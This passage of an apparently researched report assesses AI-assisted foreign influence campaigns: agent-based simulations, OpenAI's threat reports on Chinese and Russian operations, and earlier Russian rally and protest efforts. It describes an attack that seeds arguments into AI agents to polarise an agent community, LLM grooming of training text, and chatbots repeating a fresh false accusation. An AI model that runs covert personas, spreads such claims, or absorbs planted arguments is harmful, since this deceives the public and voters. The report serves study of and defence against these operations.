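Testing a swarm on a real country would be unethical, so researchers have begun to use simulations. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of 10,000 "civilians", each with a written persona, a place in the network and scores from 0 to 10 for attitudes such as trust in public institutions. For each of two campaigns, the researchers ran 13 matched pairs of simulations. In one run of each pair, 1,000 fake accounts directed by an AI manager tried to influence the civilians, while the other run had no fake accounts. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the *Science* paper.

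One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and raised each by 0.13 points compared with the undisturbed runs. The other campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. It also made the civilians' views of institutions more spread out, which might matter more for unrest than the small change in the average.

These numbers depend on how the simulation converts a post into a change of mind. A language model rated each post that a civilian encountered, and the program then applied a fixed rule. In simplified form:

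change in score = persuasiveness × trust in the source × repetition × the civilian's openness to change × the judge's confidence

The rule assumes persuasion, and the simulation calculates its effects across a network. In the campaign against institutions, 90 percent of the recorded exposures changed somebody's score, which seems unlikely among real people. The simulation also had one fake account for every ten civilians, a ratio that would require more than 30 million fake accounts in the United States. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

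*GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a community whose members really are AI agents. It recreated discussions from MoltBook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post to one another, using groups of 30 to 50 agents. The topics came from the site's forums on consciousness and emergence, and included what it means for an agent to say it wants something. An attacker gave 10 percent of the agents (three to five) arguments for views they already held. Neutral-looking discussion posts then prompted those agents to repeat the arguments to the others.

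The variance of opinion rose from 0.098 to 0.146 on average, on a measure that cannot exceed 1. Hiding the targeted agents' posts from the rest of the group removed most of the increase, so the effect came mainly from arguments spreading. Targeting more agents did not reliably make the effect larger. This is a real finding about AI communities but weak evidence about voters, because the agents' memory systems kept, on average, 85 percent of an argument in one unbroken stretch of its original wording. Few people could remember a post they had scrolled past that exactly.

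*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) placed AI agents on maps of real connections between Reddit and Twitter users, and turned up to six of the agents into manipulators. Polarization rose most when the manipulators never changed their opinions and worked in several communities. When other agents could influence the manipulators in return, the network often drifted back towards its normal state. Countermeasures such as more varied feeds reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Unlike a foreign operator who opens a new account, the manipulators took over accounts that already had followers, and nobody could unfollow them.

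The false-consensus argument has found less support in simulation. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, compared one hostile account with four while holding constant how often agents saw hostile posts. If apparent agreement persuades, four accounts should work better than one. Across 448 trials, some of them without any hostile account, four had no reliable advantage. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinion 0.06 points further than one among agents built on smaller models, and 0.04 points less among those built on larger ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. However, this was a mild test because each agent saw only one hostile post per round, and so never saw several hostile accounts agreeing at once.

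Simulated agents probably behave differently from citizens, for several reasons. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) drift towards agreement even without an assigned persona. This could hide polarization that would appear among people. The agents in a run often share one underlying model, so they may all accept or all resist the same argument. Usman and Williamson note that their agents lack emotions, long-term relationships and information from outside the platform. The agents' opinions are also hard to measure. In an earlier part of Usman and Williamson's project, two AI judges agreed on an agent's final position only 44 percent of the time, and the other three simulations also rely on language models to rate or report opinions.

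The outcomes in all four simulations are opinions or the wording of posts. None includes street protest, police or the risk of arrest, so they provide no direct evidence about unrest.

### The dispute over content and distribution

Sceptics of the swarm argument reply that propagandists have always had enough text but too few people willing to read and believe it. An operator can now produce a million posts in a day, but the public has no more time to read them than before. The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly the number it reaches multiplied by the share it convinces, and adding unread posts increases neither.

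OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) has a section headed "Distribution matters". CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, which argues for American use of AI agents in influence operations abroad, accepts that even the best content is less effective when poorly targeted or timed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's *Cheap Tricks* (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of the campaigns it reviewed, but their quality stayed low.

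Channels that people already trust are especially scarce. A local newspaper or popular podcaster has usually spent years winning an audience, while a new account starts without one. Part of the swarm argument strengthens this objection, because Schroeder and colleagues expect users and platforms to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame if AI posts flood people's feeds. That would make it harder for an unknown persona to get noticed.

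The proponents answer that a persona can build its own audience. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that swarms can copy a community's tone, "build credibility over time" and adjust to how people react. A persona in a gardening group might give good advice about tomatoes for a year before it mentions politics. It doesn't need a viral post, because it talks to people one at a time. If real people kept answering, a thousand personas that each held 20 conversations a day would hold more than seven million in a year, far more than a small office of human operators could manage.

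Marcus and colleagues say this has begun, citing a Russia-linked network of 968 AI-assisted accounts on X that the US Justice Department disrupted in 2024. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) describes adversaries using AI systems that adopt personas and mimic human behaviour. These examples show that operators are building such accounts, but not that people trust them. Evidence of trust would include real users returning to a persona, recommending it to friends or taking its advice on something that matters to them.

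The objection that public attention is scarce mostly doesn't apply to harassment or LLM grooming. Harassment only has to reach its target, and LLM grooming only has to reach the software that collects training text. However, neither leads directly to a riot.

Much depends on how quickly a persona gains real followers and how long the platform takes to remove it. If, for illustration, each persona gained 50 followers a month, one removed after two months would have reached 100 people. One that lasted three years would have 1,800 followers, and a thousand like it would have up to 1.8 million between them. Sceptics expect personas to be removed quickly, while proponents expect them to last. Even a long-lived persona would have to get its followers to trust it on politics, since people who take its gardening advice may not join a protest it promotes.

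## Reports on exposed campaigns that used AI

Much of the public evidence on how people respond to AI-assisted campaigns comes from the companies whose products the operators use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans accounts it links to covert influence operations and publishes case studies of some of those operations. Social media platforms, research firms and intelligence agencies also release findings. The case studies can include details that outsiders would otherwise never see, such as an operator's instructions or progress reports, but they cover only detected campaigns.

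### How investigators find and attribute campaigns

An AI company can read its users' requests and, when one looks suspicious, search online for the text its model wrote in response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes how exact matches led investigators from a few ChatGPT accounts to a range of X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the operator.

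The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, lists two other signs that companies have used to detect campaigns: bots acting in coordination and suspicious use of an API, which lets a program automatically request large volumes of text from a model. Companies also share leads. OpenAI began one investigation after a tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Meta banned the Facebook pages involved.

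Working out who is behind a campaign often depends on its operators' small mistakes. In one of OpenAI's cases, people posing as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy typed their requests in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours. In another, a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally named "Farmtown5", and some pages in the same network had administrators in Russia. A commentator on African affairs called "Dr Manuel Godsin" was credited with 53 articles, but the Norwegian university that had supposedly awarded his doctorate had no record of him. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

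Clues like these are a more reliable guide to which country a campaign came from than to who commissioned it. A contractor may be working for a government, a party or a businessman, and the prompts often don't reveal which. OpenAI therefore tends to write that accounts "likely originated" in a country, which is a weaker claim than saying that its government ordered the campaign.

### The Breakout Scale

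OpenAI rates many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, set out six categories for researchers who can see where a campaign's posts have spread but do not know what its operators wanted to achieve. Suppose that a foreign operator invents a rumour about discarded ballots:

1. **Category One:** The rumour stays in one community on one platform, such as a circle of X accounts that follow each other.
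2. **Category Two:** It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community across several platforms.
3. **Category Three:** It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. **Category Four:** Mainstream news outlets repeat it.
5. **Category Five:** A celebrity, a political candidate or another prominent person repeats it.
6. **Category Six:** It leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

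The first five categories describe exposure, so a campaign could reach the fifth without changing anyone's mind. A campaign can qualify for the sixth by calling for violence, even if nobody responds, so reaching that category doesn't prove mobilisation. PRISONBREAK, a network whose AI-made posts urged Iranians to rise up against their government, could qualify for those calls alone.

The scale also rates campaigns by how they spread rather than by how many people they reach. OpenAI placed two of its February cases at the low end of Category Four because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published the campaigns' articles. One campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian detained by Argentine authorities and described in the press as a cult leader. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. The other, which used the Godsin name, had about 3,000 followers on its most popular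 known Facebook page. A Russian campaign with one post that drew more than 150,000 views got a lower rating, Category Three, because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick it up.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The largest effort in OpenAI's 2026 reports came to light because a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wanted help with paperwork. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The proposed campaign would use fake accounts to attack her position on immigration, complain about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right sympathies and stir up anger over American tariffs.

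ChatGPT refused to help a user with the campaign. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. The report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag.

Investigators found very little sign of an audience. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each. Its posts on X typically got no likes, replies or shares, and its most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so investigators probably saw only part of the campaign.

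The campaign against Takaichi was part of a much larger programme that the user called "cyber special operations". According to one draft report, the programme had 300 operators in a single province. According to other updates, it had equivalent teams in other provinces, used thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, and was active on over 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI could not confirm these numbers, and officials writing to their superiors have a reason to inflate them. For the same reason, the user's less flattering figures are more believable. The user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 3 in every 1,000) got more than 300 shares or comments.

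Much of the programme aimed to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party, which does not require a large audience. Operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. According to the user, others posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also described filing thousands of complaints against the X account of another critic, Hui Bo, and OpenAI found that X had restricted the account. According to the reports, some targets had posted less or given up. If so, the campaign harmed individual critics, but that is very different from turning a country's people against each other.

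AI was only part of this work. The user wrote that teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download. There were also references to using AI to monitor targets, translate and write posts. But the programme employed at least several hundred people, and little in it resembles the self-directing AI swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

### The "Fish Food" tweets

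The February report also covers Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI named the case "Fish Food". Someone connected to the network used ChatGPT to produce posts for Rybar's own channels and batches of short English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts not openly linked to Rybar.

On at least one occasion, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

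The comparison is small but useful because the same model wrote the tweets from the same instructions. The top account had roughly 700 times as many followers as the bottom one and got more than 2,600 times as many views. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are too few to settle the matter, and popular accounts may differ in other ways, such as how often X recommends them. Still, the result favours the sceptics in the dispute over content and distribution, because accounts with an audience were scarce and the model could not supply them.

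The same user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for paid campaigns in Africa, some of which went well beyond posting. One described a team for interfering in elections, with local agents and large public events. Another outlined a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so they are evidence only of what the network hoped to sell.

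### Data centres, tariffs and an invented institute

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that posed as ordinary people and commented on American technology policy. One group complained on X that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, posting comments and cartoons next to links to real news stories about the power grid. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

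The other group criticised American tariffs and technological dominance. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump in their cartoons and to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. X accounts that shared this group's posts also falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One, the lowest on the scale, and found that neither group had gained much engagement from real users.

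Both campaigns took up arguments that Americans were already having, much as Soviet officers had done with race. The complaint about electricity prices also had a basis in ordinary local reporting. It remains a domestic complaint even when a foreign account repeats it, and OpenAI itself describes the debate as legitimate.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website claimed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts, and credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

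Alongside the borrowed articles, the institute published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and reports that attacked France, Germany and the European Union. One report referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, which suggests that someone had machine-translated a Russian text.

Most of the institute's social media posts got few views. Telegram channels connected to the operation did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation as a whole at the lower end of Category Three. The operation clearly took a lot of work, but AI did only a modest part of it. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, and the site got its credibility from the names and articles of real academics.

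### Foreign activity in the 2026 midterms

The American congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were an obvious target for foreign operators. US officials distinguish influence (attempts to change what voters think) from interference (attacks on voting systems or the count). Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, reported on a classified intelligence assessment that Congress received shortly before the vote. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, said that Russia was trying to damage their party and voters' confidence. China was making more targeted efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active. No country was trying to hack voting systems or change votes.

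This description comes from two politicians whose own party was a target, but it resembles the intelligence agencies' findings about earlier elections. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites people familiar with a classified review of that election. They said that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns, and that officials had found no evidence of successful interference by any of them. Russia's campaign was the largest and favoured Trump. These people did not describe any measurement of how many voters the campaigns persuaded.

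Such reviews take time. The agencies finished their review of 2024 the following year, and its conclusions reached the press only in September 2026. Early evidence on the midterms therefore consists mostly of pre-vote warnings and investigations of single incidents.

The most prominent incident concerned James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began there, an X account posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused him of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video within a day, before X suspended the account. The research firm Graphika and others traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for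 videos of fake whistleblowers. The group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in the previous election.

A separate deepfake of Talarico came from a domestic political campaign and is not evidence of foreign activity.

The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the Russian video's claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the subject. The claim was at most about a day old, so the chatbots had presumably found it by searching the web rather than learned it in training. Researchers use the term "data void" for this situation, in which people ask about a new claim before any reliable source has written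 about it and can find only the false version.

Brandt argues that a chatbot makes a false claim seem authoritative by giving it as an answer, and takes it to a wider audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible. The point about audience is harder to support, because there is no count of how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico that day, and the people most likely to ask had probably heard the rumour already. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. The figure of 850,000 is large for a covert campaign, but it does not show how many viewers lived in Texas, believed the video or changed their vote.

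### The retreat of US monitoring

The United States had fewer people watching for such campaigns in 2026 than in 2024. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in 2022, had coordinated intelligence agencies' work on covert foreign campaigns. According to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scaled it back in 2025 and moved its work to other parts of her office. Republicans supported this because they thought the government's fight against disinformation had suppressed conservatives' speech.

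Issue One's *America Exposed* (2025) also reports the closure that same year of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and a State Department office that countered foreign information manipulation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had helped states protect their elections, lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff. On election day in 2024, it had run a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. The New York Times reported on the eve of the midterms that the agency would be largely absent this time, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

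States tried to fill the gap. In *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, by the news site NOTUS, Minnesota's election chief, Steve Simon, said his state had paid private firms for security tests and practice exercises, but that a state could not "go to a store and buy" intelligence briefings. Lyngaas and Perez found in *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* that federal officials worried state administrators had grown suspicious even of routine messages from the FBI.

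Some of the work continued. According to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026), Gabbard's office said its briefings matched those of earlier election years, and Himes and Warner reported better access to intelligence under her successor, Jay Clayton. But members of Congress can receive a classified briefing without local election officials learning that a particular video is fake. CNN, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), found that the channels for passing such warnings to election officials were at their weakest since 2016.

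*Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that senior Democrats had asked social media and AI firms for stronger protection against foreign campaigns and deceptive AI content. The Brennan Center wants the firms to publish regular reports on the operations they find.

These cuts affect the evidence about foreign campaigns as well as the defence against them. If fewer people look for campaigns, they will probably expose fewer, so a year with few reported campaigns could mean either that operators did less or that investigators missed more.

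### What reports on exposed campaigns leave out

Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, calls the companies' threat reports a "glimpse" of how adversaries are changing tactics. But the exposed campaigns are not a random sample. Suppose that 80 out of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 20 are skilful, and that investigators catch 80 percent of the clumsy ones but only 10 percent of the skilful ones. They would expose 64 clumsy campaigns and two skilful ones. Skilful campaigns would make up a fifth of the total but only 3 percent of the public record, so anyone judging by that record would underestimate how capable foreign operators are.

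A campaign with millions of readers attracts journalists and researchers, so a very large successful campaign is less likely to stay secret than a small one. It is easier to imagine a successful campaign that was widely seen but never recognised as foreign.

Company reports can also miss groups that run downloadable models on their own computers, because the company has no prompts to read. None of the material that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi appeared to come from its own models. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because one user asked ChatGPT for a plan, which ChatGPT refused to give, and later for help with a status report. If the user had been more careful and taken both requests to a Chinese model, the case might never have become public.

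The companies also have an interest in what their reports conclude. OpenAI sells AI text, so it benefits from its finding that AI text was not the decisive factor in its cases. Its June report presents data centres as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and connects some criticism of them to China, and OpenAI itself needs many data centres. Its accounts of what its models refused to do are also good publicity. These interests do not make the evidence false, and anyone can look up a public post's view count, but outsiders cannot check which cases the company chose not to publish.

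Enforcement may also partly explain the low engagement. The campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first days, and nobody knows how it would have done if the platforms had not acted against them. The record therefore shows how campaigns perform when companies try to stop them, and is a poor guide to what would happen if companies stopped trying.

OpenAI's reports also do not compare what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) describes this comparison as the only rigorous test of influence.

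### Low engagement as groundwork

Some researchers think that view counts don't capture what newer campaigns are trying to achieve. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale, which suits campaigns that try to go viral, works badly for those that don't need a wide audience. For example, a persona that had won the trust of 30 people in one local group would still be in Category One. The paper quotes an April 2025 report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on a business that used Claude to run fake political personas for paying clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators needed new ways to assess operations built on "relationship building and community integration".

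OpenAI likewise considers the Burke Institute's infrastructure more significant than its audience, because the operators could later expand a credible-looking institution and its channels. The Chinese operators behind the data-centre posts also had written long-term plans, which included creating Facebook personas with believable daily lives, keeping spare accounts in case of bans, and repeatedly testing topics and formats.

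Operators appear to keep some accounts and websites and return to them. One X account insulted a Chinese dissident over five days in January 2025, stopped posting for ten months, then attacked Takaichi in November. A website that published dissidents' personal details still appeared in the Chinese user's reports more than a year after OpenAI exposed it in May 2024.

But a network can survive for years without growing. Meta linked the Chinese network Spamouflage to law enforcement in 2023, and the campaign against Takaichi used some of the same websites and methods. More than two years later, the campaign's videos were getting four views. If the network has been laying groundwork, it has achieved very little. The argument fits the Burke Institute's Telegram channels better, since they already have thousands of followers, and it fits Rybar best. But Rybar's audience is on a Russian-language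 channel under its own name, which is of limited use to anyone hoping to pass as an American.

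## Cases in which foreign operators tried to start protests or revolts

Most of the campaigns in OpenAI's reports tried to change opinions. In a few other cases, foreign operators tried to get people onto the streets. These cases are the most direct evidence about mobilisation. The two best documented took place in the United States, largely before generative AI was widely used, so they also give some idea of what operators could already do without it.

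### The Internet Research Agency's rallies

Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company, posed as Americans around the 2016 election. According to special counsel Robert Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice, the company wrote in an internal manual in March 2015 that the main goal of its American work was "destabilization of political life" and social tension. Its methods included supporting the most radical Facebook users and movements opposed to the government.

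That spring the company advertised free hot dogs in New York to test whether it could gather a crowd while operating from another continent. The response on Facebook encouraged the staff to use the site's event pages much more, according to an investigation by the Russian news outlet RBC, which the Senate Intelligence Committee cites in its report on Russian social media campaigns.

The method soon became fairly standard. A fake American group announced a rally, and its operators privately messaged large numbers of followers to ask them to come. They picked a real American who showed interest to act as coordinator, usually explaining that they themselves were out of town or busy that day. They then told journalists about the rally and referred them to the coordinator. Afterwards they posted photographs of the rally on the group's page, which helped make the group look real.

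Mueller's team identified dozens of these rallies, the earliest a "confederate rally" planned for Houston in November 2015. Some drew few people or none, and others drew hundreds. Facebook counted at least 130 events promoted by 13 of the Internet Research Agency's pages. About 62,500 users said they would attend one, an average of roughly 480 per event. Nobody knows how many of them went, but Mueller's description suggests that most of the crowds were smaller than that average.

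The Houston rallies of 21 May 2016 came closest to setting Americans against each other in person. One of the company's pages, "Heart of Texas", promoted Texan secession and eventually had more than 250,000 followers. It advertised a protest called "Stop Islamization of Texas" at noon outside the Islamic Da'wah Center. Another of its pages, "United Muslims of America", had more than 325,000 followers and advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The advertising cost $200, and neither set of advertisements mentioned the other event. Both groups turned up and shouted at each other while local television covered it live.

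John Kelly, a social media researcher, told the Senate committee that this was "kind of like arming two sides in a civil war". The comparison is too strong, because the clash remained verbal and the committee gives no figure for the size of either crowd. But both invitations came from the same office in St Petersburg, so the operation set the time and place and very probably caused the confrontation. It did not create hostility to Islam in Texas, or the wish to oppose that hostility.

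The followers of "Heart of Texas" never became a secession movement with elected leaders, and the state government did not try to leave the Union. Some followers may not have lived in Texas, and even if all of them had, they would have made up less than 1 percent of its population.

From June 2016 until the vote, almost all the company's rallies were about the presidential election. On 20 August it promoted rallies for Donald Trump across Florida, and people turned out in Fort Lauderdale, Coral Springs and other places. Trump's campaign posted about the Miami rally on his Facebook page, apparently believing that ordinary supporters had organised it. In November the company organised rallies in New York both for and against the president-elect, according to the US indictment that the Senate committee cites. New Yorkers were already marching against Trump that week, so a large turnout there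 would be weak evidence that the company could draw a crowd. People who attend a rally for a candidate they already support are doing something ordinary, even if a foreign company arranged the rally.

The company also paid people, and its budget had a line for "activists" from March 2016. A woman in Florida received more than $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform, and an activist received a similar sum in connection with several rallies for black social justice after the election. Other payments covered flyers, bullhorns and the materials for a mock prison cell. A company spreadsheet listed more than 100 Americans whom the staff had recruited for such tasks. RBC estimated that the company spent about $80,000 on 100 activists, who organised about 40 protests, or about $2,000 a protest.

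These are small sums for a company whose parent project had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million, although that budget also paid for work in Russia and other countries. Recruits to hire a van or hold a placard evidently cost little once the staff had found them. Finding them took longer, because the staff relied on pages that had gained a following over months by posting about race, religion, guns or immigration.

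Alexander Sharavin, who headed a military research institute in Moscow, used Britain to illustrate how much such work depends on the target. Telling people there that the Queen is bad would not start a revolution, he said, because "the necessary conditions are absent". The United States had many angry disputes for the company to exploit in 2016. Whatever effect the company's posts had on attitudes, people went home after its rallies, and none of the rallies grew into unrest that lasted for weeks.

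### Ionov and the American groups he paid

Aleksandr Ionov, a Moscow activist, paid existing American organisations. He ran the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia, which the Russian government funded, and reported to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. US prosecutors charged him in July 2022, alleging that he had directed political groups in Florida, Georgia and California (U.S. Department of Justice, *Russian National Charged With Conspiring To Have U.S. Citizens Act As Illegal Agents*).

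The Florida group was the African People's Socialist Party, which Omali Yeshitela had founded in 1972 and still led. Ionov paid for Yeshitela to visit Moscow in May 2015 and again that September. After the second trip, Yeshitela told colleagues that Ionov's movement was clearly an instrument of the Russian government and that "this does not disturb us."

At Ionov's request, the party published a petition accusing the United States of genocide against African people. In January 2016 he pledged $12,000 for a four-city tour of demonstrations on the same theme, but only $7,000 arrived, according to Chief Judge William Pryor's account of the case for the appeal court in *United States of America v. Augustus C. Romain, Jr* (2026). Ionov's colleagues asked for links and a report on attendance, and Yeshitela guessed that Ionov had to justify the spending to somebody. The party had campaigned on such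 issues for decades, but one of its leaders thanked Ionov for "envisioning such actions", so this tour probably would not have happened without him.

In California, Ionov supported a group that wanted the state to secede, and he paid part of the cost of its demonstration at the Capitol in Sacramento in early 2018. Prosecutors alleged that he also tried to get the group's founder to enter the governor's office.

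Ionov's FSB contact was at first disappointed that the demonstration had not caused more discord, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russian national charged with sowing US secessionist discord at behest of FSB*. Ionov then sent him news coverage of the secession movement, reminded him of his request for "turmoil", and wrote "there you go". Like the Chinese officials who drafted progress updates with ChatGPT, Ionov had a reason to present modest results as a success, and he could offer only a few press cuttings as evidence.

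Californian secession had failed to get onto the ballot by then. Yes California, the best-known campaign, needed 585,407 signatures by 25 July 2017 for a vote in 2018. Its president, Louis Marinelli, lived partly in the Russian city of Yekaterinburg but denied that the Russian government was behind the campaign, according to Snopes (2017). In April 2017 he withdrew the petition and said he would seek permanent residency in Russia, Courthouse News reported. Even if voters had approved secession, it would have required the consent of two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the other states, which help with a demonstration could not have secured.

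Ionov's last American project was a response to the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 he asked for protests against Meta, which he accused of allowing calls for violence against Russians. He booked flights and hotels for Augustus Romain and three associates. Romain, a former member of Yeshitela's party, had founded the Black Hammer Party in Georgia. Ionov sent the group designs for their banners and asked for plenty of photographs and videos to give to the Russian media. After the protest, Romain wrote to him, "With more time I can get a bigger crowd." Yeshitela's party held its own demonstrations against Facebook in California at Ionov's request.

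Ionov cared more about the photographs than about the size of the crowd. A Russian news site could present a handful of people outside an office in San Francisco as Americans rising up against censorship. Some of what looks like an attempt to destabilise the United States may therefore have had an audience in Russia, including the people paying Ionov.

Prosecutors later added four Americans to the case, none of them from the Californian group: Yeshitela, his colleagues Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel, and Romain. In September 2024 a jury convicted all four of conspiring to act as agents of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. It acquitted Yeshitela, Hess and Nevel of the more serious charge of acting as such agents, which Romain had not faced. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Yeshitela said afterwards that the jury had failed to convict them of working for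 anyone "except Black people".

The court gave Romain five years' probation and the other three defendants three years each, with 300 hours of community service and no fine, according to FOX 13 News' *3 Uhuru group members given no jail time and no fine*. A federal appeal court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026. Ionov and the two FSB officers charged with him remain at large. The defendants had argued that the case punished political speech. Pryor replied that the law applies whatever the message and whichever government gives the orders, and that an agent who notifies the attorney general can say anything.

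The verdict established an agreement to act under Russian direction, which does not require proof that anyone was persuaded. Prosecutors also presented evidence that Ionov was interested in local elections in St Petersburg, Florida, and had described one candidate to the FSB as someone "whom we supervise". They acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens Convicted of Conspiring to Act as Illegal Agents* that there was no evidence he had succeeded in influencing the elections.

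### PRISONBREAK

PRISONBREAK was a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Its operators used AI and seem to have had no organisers on the ground. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies digital threats, published an investigation of the network in *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but they made about 99.5 percent of their posts after the start of 2025.

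Their boldest attempt came on 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, when Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. Iran holds many political prisoners there. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18 local time, according to Human Rights Watch, and the network posted as follows:

- At 11:52, one account reported an explosion at the prison.
- At 12:05, another posted an AI-made video that appeared to show the prison's entrance being hit. Several international news outlets took it for real and republished it.
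- From 12:36, the accounts called on people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them that the area was safe.

One of these appeals got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the others got hardly any. No crowd freed the prisoners, and Iranian security forces took control of the site that afternoon and moved the prisoners elsewhere. The fake video would rank in at least Category Four on the Breakout Scale because mainstream outlets repeated it, but the appeals that followed it failed.

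This failure is weak evidence about protest in general. The accounts were asking people to walk to a prison that had just been bombed and face armed guards there, which few people would do even for a close friend, let alone a stranger on X.

The network had made an easier request in the days before. From 20 June it asked Iranians to stand on their balconies at eight in the evening and shout "Death to Khamenei", referring to the country's supreme leader. It posted at least nine videos in which people seemed to be doing so, and these got between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, far more than its usual posts. For several of the videos, PRISONBREAK accounts cropped footage that unrelated accounts had posted days earlier and presented it as scenes from their own neighbourhoods. In another, the picture looped while the sound carried on, because somebody had added chanting from a different recording.

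This tactic is close to adding fake participants to Granovetter's model, in which people join once they believe that enough others have. Balcony protests suit it because people shouting in the dark can't see how many others are taking part. But Iranians had protested this way before, and the copied footage suggests that some were already shouting that week. Nobody has measured whether the videos led more people to join.

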